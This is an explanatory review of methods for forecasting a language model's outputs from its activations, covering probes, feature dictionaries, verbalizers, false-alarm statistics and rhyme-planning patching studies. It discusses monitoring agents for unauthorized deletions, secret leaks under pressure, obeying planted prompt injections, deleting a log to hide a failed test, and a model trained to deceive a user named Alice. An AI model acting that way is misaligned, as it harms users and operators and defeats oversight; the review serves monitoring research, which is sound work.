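# False-positive rates when decoding a language model's planned outputs from its activations

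## How a model's upcoming output is read from its activations

A language model writes text in small pieces, and for each piece it computes a large set of intermediate numbers, called activations. Several research groups have built methods that use these numbers to predict what the model will write or do later, such as the rhyme at the end of a line of verse, the answer at the end of a stretch of reasoning, or an action further into a task. Such a prediction can serve as an early warning because it comes before the output exists. A false positive is a prediction of an output that never comes, and a method's false-positive rate is the share of cases without that output in which the method predicts it anyway. The rate depends on how the method works, but how much trouble it causes depends just as much on how rare the predicted output is.

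### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. The same prompt can therefore lead to quite different outcomes, and small differences in wording can affect which one occurs. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski et al., 2026) gives an example in which one response to a prompt opened with "Okay, so I need to" and another with "Alright, so I need to". The model had a 70% chance of complying with the request after the first opening and a 40% chance after the second.

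Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way of describing them that later work adopted. Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back to it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and there is one at every token position. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the newest position into probabilities for the next token. The vectors the model computes at each layer and token are its activations, which many papers call hidden states.

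Each layer contains a small feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time, and attention, which moves information only from earlier positions to later ones. The computation at token 30 can therefore use what the model stored at token 10, but not the reverse.

### Why present activations bear on later text

A language model's activations hold some information about tokens beyond the next one, even though its training objective concerns only the next token. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) used the activations at a single token in GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion parameters, to predict the model's later tokens. From some layers, they could match those tokens with more than 48% accuracy.

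In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) proposed two explanations for why a model's activations contain information useful for later tokens. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something at token 10 because it will help at token 31, even though it doesn't help with token 11. Attention makes this possible, and training encourages it, since an error at token 31 sends a correction back through attention to the computation at token 10. Under "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what the next token needs, and that information also happens to be useful later.

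To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues trained some models "myopically", so that errors on later tokens could not correct the computation at earlier ones. On an artificial task designed so that a model can do well only by computing in advance, the ordinary model reached an error of 0.0074, while the myopic one reached 1.26, no better than a model that always outputs zero. On natural language, the gap was much smaller for small models such as GPT-2, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. The gap grew with model size, however, and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

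Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe another way such features can arise. A transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so a computation that is useful at one position also runs at positions where it has no immediate use. They then tested whether the components of Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with the most pre-caching also best predict tokens up to five places ahead. The correlation was negative, and they take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The test covers only one small model and a short distance, and the trend Wu and colleagues saw with size suggests more pre-caching in larger models, so the question looks open for those models.

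The distinction matters for false alarms because a method can predict an output quite well by detecting something that only tends to precede it. When the precursor appears but the output does not, the method still raises an alarm.

### Probes, dictionaries and verbalizers

Any method that turns activations into a claim about upcoming output is, in what follows, a reader. The simplest reader is a linear probe, a small classifier that computes one probability from one activation vector:

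p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the activation vector, w a list of weights of the same length, and b a constant. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks w and b so that p is high for examples labelled 1 and low for examples labelled 0. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) does this by minimising the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the labelled examples, plus a penalty on large weights. For forecasting, the labels come from what the model goes on to write. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, let the model write its whole response, and took the label from that response, such as which answer it gave or whether it declined to answer. This required no hand labelling, and fewer than a thousand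 examples were often enough. Kortukov and colleagues wanted probabilities as labels, so they cut each response after every sentence, sampled ten new continuations from each cut, and used the share that showed the behaviour. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), the label is the token that the model wrote k places later, and the probe gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Some tokens are easy to guess because they are common, so the study compares its probes with a baseline that uses only token frequencies.

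A dictionary of features starts without any label. A sparse autoencoder, the usual form, learns a large set of vectors d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, such that a weighted sum of a few of them approximately rebuilds any given activation:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …, with most of the weights f equal to zero.

Each vector with its weight is a feature. A transcoder also has features, but they have to reproduce the output of a feed-forward network from that network's input, so they describe a step of computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features describe a stored state. People, or another model, then inspect the texts on which a feature is active and name it. If a feature named "rabbit" is strongly active at the end of a line of verse, a researcher may treat that as a forecast that the model will soon write "rabbit". But the name may capture only something correlated with what the feature does,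 and then fail on different data, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out. Researchers can also switch a feature off to see its effect. Rofin and colleagues set one feature at a time to zero in Gemma 2 and measured how much the predictions changed at each later token.

Verbalizers describe in words what they read from activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert activations from one model into the prompt of a fine-tuned copy, followed by an ordinary question, which can be about the next tokens. Part of the copy's training was to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, ask no question and instead train the verbalizer to write a free description from which a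 second model can rebuild the activation. They applied this method to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at the line break after a first line ending in "grab it". The descriptions repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and the model's second line did end in "rabbit". But verbalizers can also invent details, such as naming a particular king when the text is about a historical dynasty and never mentions him. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also criticizes verbalizers for being vague. Their descriptions come without a score, so researchers must decide which ones amount to a forecast before they can count false positives.

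### Predicting an output and detecting one

The same probe formula can detect a property of existing text or forecast text still to come, depending on the label. In the grammaticality study, h comes from the last token of a finished sentence and the label records whether that sentence is grammatical, so the probe detects a property of existing text. Detection and forecasting are easy to confuse because a behaviour often shows in the text well before it is complete, so a probe that seems to forecast the behaviour may be responding to text already written.

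Kortukov and colleagues tested how much detecting a behaviour differs from forecasting it. They used four open-weight reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before the answer, and six behaviours, including refusing a request and obeying an instruction hidden in the input data. They trained one probe on activations at every sentence of the response and another only on activations at the final answer, where the behaviour has already happened. Depending on the model and behaviour, the probe trained on every sentence picked the likelier outcome 64% to 91% of the time. The probe trained only on final answers was clearly worse through the early and middle reasoning, caught up somewhat in the last third, and was about equal once the model had written the answer. A probe that detects a behaviour well can therefore be poor at forecasting it, and a single accuracy figure averaged over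 a whole response can hide this. It helps to know the lead time, meaning how long before the output the reading was made.

Verbalizers in particular can also mislead because activations hold much of the preceding text. A verbalizer can reconstruct that text and guess the continuation from it, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls text inversion. The guess may well be right, but someone with only the text could have made it too. The natural check is to compare the verbalizer with a predictor that sees only the text.

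### Counting hits and errors

Most readers give a score, such as the p of a linear probe. To get a yes or no, the user sets a threshold, and the reader raises a flag (or alarm) whenever the score exceeds it. Suppose that an agent, a model that acts through software tools, completes 1,000 runs, and that in 20 of them it deletes a file it had no permission to delete. A reader scores every run before the deletion could take place. These numbers are invented:

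| | Deletion follows | No deletion follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader flags the run | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Reader does not flag it | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call this a confusion matrix. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* explains that it assumes every case belongs fully to one of two classes. That assumption is mostly reasonable for deleted files.

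The base rate is the share of runs in which the event occurs, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of runs with the event that the reader flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of runs without the event that the reader flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged runs in which the event occurs, 16 of 65, or about 25%.

The false-positive rate and the precision both count the same 49 errors. These are 5% of the 980 harmless runs, which is the false-positive rate, but about 75% of the 65 flags, which leaves a precision of about 25%. The percentages differ this much because the deletion is rare. Some papers report specificity, which is 100% minus the false-positive rate, or 95% here. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that people tend to draw the wrong conclusion from specificity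 when the data has few positive cases. Overall accuracy can mislead too, because this reader is right in 947 of 1,000 runs, while one that never flagged anything would be right in 980.

All of these figures except the base rate are calculated at a single threshold. Raising the threshold can remove both true and false flags, so recall and the false-positive rate can only fall or stay the same. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a single threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate across all thresholds. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen run with the event scores higher than a randomly chosen run without it, counting a tie as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

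In the example there are 20 × 980 = 19,600 such pairs. In 16 × 931 = 14,896 of them, the run with the deletion is above the threshold and the other is below it, so the reader ranks them correctly. In 4 × 49 = 196, the positions are reversed, so it ranks them wrongly. In the remaining 4,508 pairs, both runs are on the same side of the threshold, and the table does not show which scored higher. The reader's AUROC could therefore be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.99.

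## When a flagged intention counts as a false alarm

In the deletion example, 49 flags came before runs in which the agent deleted nothing. In some of these runs, the model may never have been heading towards a deletion, and a better decoder would not have flagged them. In others, a deletion may have been likely but did not happen, and no decoder could have done better.

### The event, the window and the outcome

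A false alarm is a flag whose stated event does not happen within the stated time window. A flag can only be right or wrong if it includes both an event and a time window, and if someone observes what happened.

The time window alone can determine whether a flag counts as a false alarm. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) had one AI agent press another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as a credential for releasing software. A probe scored each of the second agent's calls, which are single requests to the model that end in a reply or a tool call. Raghav labelled the same calls in three ways, by whether the agent leaked the secret in that call, in that round or the next, or at any point in the episode. In one episode, the agent refused in rounds two to five and posted the secret in round six. A flag in round three is correct under the "any point" label and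 a false alarm under the other two.

The event also needs a careful definition. Raghav counted any output that contained the exact secret as a leak, even in two episodes where the agent wrote the secret back into the protected file, which its rule allowed.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues that a claim about alarms must also state its unit, such as a single attempt or a whole task. Gao had an agent attempt each task ten times, so one task can contain both a false alarm on a harmless attempt and a correct flag on a harmful one.

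### Five ways for a flag to fail

Sometimes the activations did not represent any intention to delete something. Either the probe responded to something that often accompanies deletions, or a verbalizer described a deletion that the activations did not represent.

An agent can also consider an option and reject it. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that encounter a prompt injection, an instruction planted in the data they read. They ran each agent several times from the point where it read the instruction. In banking tasks where the reruns had different outcomes, most runs that went on to obey the instruction discussed it early in their reasoning, but so did nearly half of the runs that resisted it. A decoder that responds to the discussion will flag both kinds of run.

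In other runs the model settles on an answer and then changes it. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) gives an example in which a probe at first favoured answer B, in line with Python 2 syntax. The model then corrected itself, and both its written reasoning and the probe's reading changed. An early flag for B would have described the model's state correctly but failed to predict its final answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) compares the first candidate answer in a model's reasoning with its final answer, and a flag could refer to either one.

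Such reversals seem fairly rare. *REIN* (2026) compared draft answers before and after the model reflected on them. Of 747 wrong drafts, 82 became right, and of 2,454 right drafts, 22 became wrong. Together these make up about 3% of drafts, not counting wrong answers that changed to other wrong answers. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) also describes mid-reasoning shifts as "a low-base-rate event".

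A flag can also fail by chance, even when the reader's probability estimate is correct. If the true chance of a deletion is 70%, about 30% of such runs will end without one.

In the last case, the model carries out the flagged act, but the act was permitted. Raghav's probe, for instance, also flags disclosures that the operator allows. Such a flag is correct if the stated event was a disclosure, but it is a false alarm if the stated event was a breach of the rule.

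The first four cases look the same in the record of a single run because each ends without the event. Rerunning the model many times from the flagged point can help tell them apart.

| What happened | Reruns from the flagged point | Could better reading avoid the false alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing of the kind was represented | The event is about as rare as usual | Yes |
| The model weighed the option and rejected it | The event follows less often than the reader predicted | Yes |
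| The model made a choice and revised it | Either result is possible | Sometimes |
| The reader had the probability right and the model sampled another outcome | The event follows about as often as the reader predicted | No |
| The act followed but was permitted | The act follows often | Yes, if the reader can learn which acts are permitted |

How to score a flagged choice that the model later revised depends on whether the revision was foreseeable. If 95% of reruns from the flagged point still end in answer B, the reversal was an unlikely sample that no decoder could have predicted. If most reruns end in another answer, a better decoder could have learned that this early preference seldom lasts. Reruns don't show whether the model used a plan that its activations contained. Testing that requires a causal method such as activation patching.

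### How often the outcome is still open

Kortukov and colleagues measured how often the same prompt can lead to different behaviours. Three of their six test sets consist of two-option questions about taking a smaller reward sooner, self-preservation and seeking wealth. The other three let the model answer freely and contain harmful requests, instructions hidden in data, and posts by people asking whether they behaved badly. The researchers sampled ten responses to each prompt and called the model uncertain if the responses showed more than one behaviour. Models were uncertain on 23% to 88% of prompts, depending on the model and test set. The real shares are probably higher, because a behaviour with a 5% chance fails to appear in ten responses about 60% of the time.

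The researchers computed probability labels from ten continuations after each sentence, although an appendix lists 30 for the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They trained linear probes on middle-layer activations from the end of each sentence, using 100 prompts per test set, and evaluated them on another 100.

The probes' mean absolute error was about 0.2 to 0.3 on the two-option questions and typically between 0.1 and 0.2 on the free-form sets. In every setting, the probes did better than always guessing the test set's average probability. Replacing the linear probes with small neural networks reduced the error by only a few points.

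The accuracy of 64% to 91% comes from a coarser measure, in which a prediction is correct if it falls on the same side of 0.5 as the measured probability. The probes' accuracy exceeded 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and test set.

Kortukov and colleagues also used the probes to change what the model did. They generated ten candidates for each sentence and kept the one that a probe, here a small neural network, scored highest or lowest. In the DeepSeek model, the share of responses that took the smaller, sooner reward rose from 46% to 89% or fell to 5%, depending on which they kept. The effect was much weaker elsewhere. In gpt-oss-20b, for example, selecting against wealth seeking lowered it only from 7.7% to 6.3%.

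Even a perfect reader can raise many false alarms, because the accuracy figure measures how often it picks the likelier outcome, not how often the flagged behaviour follows. Suppose that 100 runs have each reached a point where the true probability of the behaviour is 0.7. The reader gives exactly 0.7 for all of them and, with a threshold of 0.5, flags them all. Its accuracy by the measure above is 100%, but the behaviour follows in only about 70 runs, so about 30 flags are false alarms. The standard deviation of that number is √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 4.6, so it will usually lie between 21 and 39.

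More generally, if the flagged runs have true probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the expected number of false alarms is

(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + (1 − p₃) + …

Raising the threshold above 0.7 would remove all 30 false alarms, but also the 70 correct flags. Nothing in the activations at that point separates the two groups, because they differ only in random draws the software hasn't made yet.

If we add 100 runs with a true probability of 0.1, which the same reader leaves unflagged, on average 80 of the 200 runs will show the behaviour. The reader will have flagged 70 of those 80, a recall of 87.5%, and 30 of the 120 runs without the behaviour, a false-positive rate of 25%. Its AUROC is 0.81, and no reader working from the same point can be expected to rank the runs better.

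### What better reading could remove

How much of the outcome is still open varies a great deal between models, and Jia and colleagues give a way to measure it. Some of the variation in outcomes lies between starting points, because some are riskier than others. The rest arises among reruns from the same starting point, and no reader can predict it from there. They define the share that is already fixed as

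V = Var(p) / (m(1 − m)),

where p is the probability of the event from each starting point and m is the overall rate of the event. In the example with 200 runs, Var(p) is 0.09 and m is 0.4, so V = 0.09 / 0.24 ≈ 0.38. The remaining 62% of the variation is left to sampling.

Jia and colleagues estimated V with AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, office and travel tasks. They replayed each episode up to the point where the agent read the planted instruction, then let it continue eight times without written reasoning and four times with it. For Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a V of 0.52 without reasoning, and the small SmolLM3-3B had 0.25 in both modes. Most false alarms at this point could therefore come from sampling for some models, while for others a better reader could gain much more.

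Decoding the activations later can reduce unavoidable errors, but it leaves less time to act. On the banking tasks, 66% of the variation was fixed when Qwen3-8B read the instruction, 78% once it had written 30% of its reasoning, and 87% once it had written 70%.

Existing readers still perform well below the best achievable level. Probes and simple text classifiers that Jia and colleagues trained on other tasks reached AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.80 when the agent read the instruction. They estimate that a reader given the true probability for each starting point would have reached 0.83 to 0.99. Better readers could close that gap. One avoidable cause is training on the wrong examples, as with the probes that Kortukov and colleagues trained only on final answers.

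Some apparent reading errors come from errors in the labels. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) introduced sampling new continuations at each token to trace how the likely outcome changes. If an outcome has probability p, estimating it from S continuations gives a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/S), which is about 0.14 for p = 0.7 and S = 10. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues checked this in *Forking Fast* (2026) by splitting 1,000 continuations per token into smaller groups. The disagreement between groups shrank almost exactly in proportion to 1/√S, as pure sampling noise would.

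Sampling noise in the labels makes Kortukov and colleagues' error figures harder to interpret. If the true probability of a behaviour is 0.7, a perfect reader will differ from a ten-sample label by 0.11 on average. In 15% of cases, the behaviour will appear in five or fewer of the ten continuations, and the reader will be marked wrong about which behaviour is likelier. An average error of 0.1 to 0.2 may therefore be partly label noise. It is unclear how much, because labels have almost no noise where the true probability is close to 0 or 1.

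The same noise can look like a change of plan. The difference between two ten-sample estimates of an unchanged probability of 0.7 has a standard deviation of about 0.2, so a drop from 0.8 to 0.6 after one sentence is weak evidence that the model revised anything. Bigelow and colleagues reduce this noise by pooling neighbouring positions between sharp changes. With 5 to 30 samples per position, pooling helps roughly as much as taking three to five times as many samples, though it does not help at the largest changes.

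Labels from a single run are even noisier. In Jia and colleagues' experiments with reasoning switched on, two runs from the same starting point had the same outcome in 65% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and task. A flag that counts as a false alarm in one evaluation could therefore count as correct in a repeat.

### When a flag stops the run

So far every run has continued to its end. If the operator instead stops each flagged run, nobody learns whether the event would have followed. In the deletion example, the operator would halt 65 runs and see 4 deletions among the other 935, so about 0.4% of unflagged runs would contain a missed deletion. The operator wouldn't know that 16 of the 65 flags were correct and 49 were false alarms, and so couldn't calculate precision, recall or the false-positive rate. Counting every halted run as a prevented deletion would wrongly put precision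 at 100%.

A controller that halts at its first alarm would also prevent later attempts at a task. Gao let all ten attempts finish before counting, and concludes that such a controller needs its own evaluation. Raghav distinguishes flags that send a call to review from flags that halt the agent. With review, the outcome can still be observed as long as the reviewer lets the run continue unchanged.

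One remedy is to log the reader's flags and let every run continue. This shows the outcome of every flagged run, but it also allows harmful actions, so it is best suited to simulated tools like Raghav's, which touch no real system. Results from a simulation may not carry over to real use. An operator who can accept some risk could instead let a random tenth of flagged runs continue and estimate precision from those.

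The other remedy is to stop the run, save its state and resample from the flagged point in an isolated copy. Jia and colleagues did this by replaying the recorded tool calls and checking that the rebuilt prompt matched the original exactly. Resampling estimates the probability of the event instead of recording a single outcome, so it can distinguish a misreading from a correct reading of an intention that happened not to be carried out in that run. To estimate recall as well, the operator must know how often the event occurs in unflagged runs.

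The drawback is the amount of computing required. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) point out in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* that estimating a probability from N reruns multiplies the already heavy computing needed for a long run by N. Kortukov and colleagues, who resampled after every sentence, needed 4 to 40 hours for each model and test set, on up to four data-centre GPUs. Resampling only at flags would take much less computing, at least when flags are rare.

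### Whether "intention" adds anything

Everything above uses the probability of an output, and one could object that calling it an intention adds nothing. Forecasting doesn't require the word. Levy and colleagues trained a copy of a reasoning model to estimate, from one finished run, how likely the original model is to give the same answer again. For the small model Qwen3.5-2B, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the measured rates. Estimates by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 from the same text had correlations of 0.22 and 0.27. The method doesn't require an explanation of what the model was trying to do or how it reached its answer.

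The objection seems right about counting false alarms, since a flag for a deletion is wrong if no deletion follows, whatever the agent intended. But intention affects what the agent does when circumstances change. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make that action just as good for the agent. Suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. He intended the payment but not the damage to the car, because he would not start the fire if the payment were certain anyway, but would still start it if the car were certain to be destroyed.

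*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) applies this test to language models. Suppose a user reports a heart attack and GPT-4 tells them to call an ambulance. If GPT-4 changes its advice once the user says an ambulance is on the way, it intended to get the user to call one.

Suppose two agents each have a 70% chance of deleting a log file, one to free disk space and the other to hide a failed test. If the operator adds disk space, the first agent no longer has a reason to delete the file, but the second still does. An activation reader that learned to give both agents 0.7 may then raise many more false alarms on the first. One could fairly describe the difference between the agents without the word "intention", as a set of probabilities under different conditions, but that set contains more information than the single probability behind a flag.

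An intention takes more evidence to establish than a likely behaviour does. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss a model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. The model may be answering by reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. They argue that researchers have to vary the situation and see how the behaviour changes to tell a reflex from a strategy. Kortukov and colleagues suggest that their probes detect the model's intentions, but their experiments measure only how likely a behaviour is. They don't test whether the behaviour would persist if the model stood to achieve something different by it.

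Ward and colleagues' behavioural test matches their definition of intention only if the agent reliably chooses the best action and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so, which is a strong assumption for a language model. An evaluator can score a flag for a likely deletion by checking whether the deletion happened. Scoring a flag for an intended deletion also requires rerunning the agent with its apparent reason removed, because an agent can intend a deletion and fail to carry it out, or delete a file as a side effect of something else.

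## Planned words in verse: information present and information used

Most experiments on whether a model relies on a plan in its activations use rhyming couplets. The end of the first line restricts how the second can end, the second line's rhyme word comes several tokens after that, and software with a pronouncing dictionary can check the rhyme. A model could select the rhyme word before it starts the second line and write towards it, or it could start the line without one and use the first line's ending to find a rhyme only near the end.

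### Rabbit and habit

The best-known evidence for planning comes from researchers at Anthropic, who in 2025 studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Jacopin (2026) describes their method and results in *Planning or Improvisation?*. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary whose features can each write to several later layers. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features and injecting one for "green" changed the last word, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. The words leading up to the rhyme could also change. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) recount in *What's the Plan?* that with "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful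 habit".

The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. When they injected a planned word in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. Neither figure is an error rate, although both are easy to mistake for one.

The first figure measures how often the dictionary revealed a plan. The other half of the poems are at worst missed plans, which the researchers attribute either to gaps in the dictionary or to the model not always planning. Measuring a false-positive rate requires cases in which the feature for a word was active but the line ended differently. The carrot couplet is one, because two word features were active and the line could end in only one of those words. A decoder that flagged every active word feature as a plan would produce at least one false positive there.

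The 70% is the success rate of an intervention in which the researchers chose the word and forced its feature on. The other 30% are failed injections, and they do not measure how often the model forms a plan of its own and then writes something else.

### Activation patching on one couplet

A probe can predict a word from information that the model never uses. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later numbers, though the task requires no planning. To find out whether the output depends on an activation, researchers have to change the activation and see what the model writes.

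Activation patching does this by copying an activation from one run into another. One of the pairs in *Where's the Plan?* works as follows:

1. Run the model on "She felt a sudden sense of fear" and save the residual stream at one token and one layer.
2. Run it on the same line ending in "fright" instead. When the computation reaches that token and layer, replace the vector there with the saved one.
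3. Leave everything else alone and let the model finish the second line, which in both prompts starts with "and hoped that".
4. Check whether the line now rhymes with "fear". In one patched run it ended "someone would appear".
5. Repeat with 20 samples for each layer, and with other pairs of words.

The share of lines that take the other prompt's rhyme shows how much the output depends on that activation. As controls, the researchers inserted a vector of zeros and a vector from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Neither often produced the "fear" rhyme, so disruption alone does not explain the effect.

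What a patch shows depends on where it is applied. The example above came from a patch on the last word of the first line, at about the first layer. That is close to changing the word itself, so even a model with no plan would rhyme with "fear" when it attended back to that word. A patch at the line break is more informative because the line break has no sound. If patching there changes the rhyme, the model must have copied information about the rhyme to the line break and used it later.

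### A signal in three families, an effect in one model

*Where's the Plan?* combined probes with patching on three families of open-weight models: Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3. The researchers first trained probes on ordinary text to see how far ahead a probe can predict when nothing constrains the later words. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. Eight tokens ahead, it was no better than a baseline that uses only token frequency, at any layer of the three models tested.

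Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote 1,200 couplets, the second lines were removed, and each model wrote its own. The rhyme word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the line break predicted it far better than probes had predicted text eight tokens ahead in ordinary writing. In the largest model of each family, the line-break probes also did better than probes one token later, despite being further from the rhyme word. In Gemma-3, this gap grew from 11 percentage points at one billion parameters to 38 points at 27 billion. Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to eight billion parameters showed no clear gap.

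Some of this accuracy probably comes from the first line's last word. Anyone who reads "fright" can guess a rhyme such as "night" or "light", and a probe can make the same guess if the activation at the line break retains some information about "fright". Probes on the last word itself did well from the early layers onwards, where the activation contains little beyond the word's identity. The study does not compare its probes with the natural baseline, a predictor that sees only that word.

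Patching then gave different results for models whose probe results had looked similar. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked in early layers and stopped working around layer 30 of 62. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth, and at its best layer it redirected 63% of second lines. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer. The table gives the share of lines that took the other prompt's rhyme when the researchers replaced the activations at every layer at once.

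| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Each figure is based on only five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each. The peak of 63% has a 95% interval of 48% to 78%, and individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. This uncertainty is too small to explain the contrast with the other models, but five pairs are too few to show much about how the effect varies across rhymes.

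The researchers also traced how the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Attention in each layer consists of many parallel units called heads. Patching just five heads in layers 28 and 30, along the path from the last word to the line break, redirected 57% of lines, about 90% of the full effect. Patching random sets of heads had no effect.

Patching shows that Gemma-3-27B follows a rhyme placed at the line break, but the model might not need the one it normally stores there. Maar and colleagues tested this by preventing later tokens from attending to the line break, and the model still rhymed well. It also rhymed well when they blocked attention only to the last word before the break, but failed when they blocked attention to both. So the line break seems to hold one of two usable copies of the rhyme.

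### Small models that rhyme without a plan at the line break

Jacopin tried to reproduce the Anthropic result on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one test, he injected a feature for the word "around" at the line break before the last line of a poem, then let Gemma 2 2B write the line. "Around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme hardly changed. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which still rhymes with the poem's own "about". A decoder that took an active "around" feature as a forecast of the rhyme would have predicted a word that did appear in the line, but at the start instead of the end.

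Jacopin also looked for features at the line break that indicated the coming rhyme, but they were no more common there than in the middle of a line. His earlier code had reported three active rhyme features at the prompt's last token, but it read activations from a different point in the layer than the one the dictionary was trained on. At the correct point, all three features were exactly zero. The detections were therefore false regardless of what the model went on to write, and a check of the features' effects on the output had not caught the mistake.

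His results with features could mean that the dictionaries missed the plan, so he also ran a patching test that needs no dictionary. He took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, where the two words had different rhymes. He copied the residual stream at the following line break from one poem to the other, at every layer, and let Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines with the patch and 4 of 1,260 without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The vectors at the line break did differ between the two poems, so they held some information about the last word, but copying them had no detectable effect on the rhyme.

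The test could detect a redirect rate of about 1.4% or more, far below the 70% from the Anthropic injections, though those used a different method. The patching result covers only Gemma 2 2B, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on these poems to be usable. Even Gemma kept the poem's own rhyme in only 357 of the 1,260 unpatched lines, so there may have been little planning to find. Jacopin describes the plan as "not recovered" rather than refuted, and says the results have no bearing on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

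### How much model size explains

Model size is the obvious explanation for the difference, and Hanna and Ameisen's study of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters offers some support for it. They count a representation as a plan only if it causes the model to write a particular later word or concept (forward planning) and also shapes the text in between so that the word fits (backward planning).

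On a short task, the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, met both conditions. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it has to choose between "a" and "an" before it can write "accountant". Features for "accountant" were already active at that point, and switching such features off made the correct "an" less likely. Only this model chose "an" reliably, though the models with four and eight billion parameters had similar features.

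Couplets gave a weaker result. The researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another rhyme. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60% for the largest. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original lines did. In the larger models, the rhyme information mostly stayed at the end of the first line until partway through the second. Features that mark the approaching end of a line then became active, and the model attended back to the earlier position to retrieve the sound.

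Maar and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that planning is universal in models with at least one billion parameters. They tested 23 models with up to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they took the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with the other, and added it to the residual stream at a single token. Adding it at the last word changed the rhyme in all 23 models. Adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

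Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a plan. A model that simply looks back for the rhyme could also show an effect at the last word, so that effect alone is weak evidence of planning in a one-billion-parameter model. Maar and colleagues provide better evidence with a second test, in which they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, leaving text such as "And stood for years, enduring every", and asked the model to fill in the missing word. All the models restored the missing rhyme more often than chance. This suggests that the earlier words of the second line led up to its ending, although shared subject matter could account for some of the result. Hanna and Ameisen used a stricter standard, requiring a steered line to suit its new rhyme better than the original line did.

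The experiments agree well on the effect at the line break, and they show that model size only partly explains it. Within Gemma-3, the effect is absent at 12 billion parameters and strong at 27 billion, but Gemma 2 shows it at 9 billion and Llama-3.1 does not show it at 70 billion. None of the studies identifies what the Gemma models have in common that the others lack.

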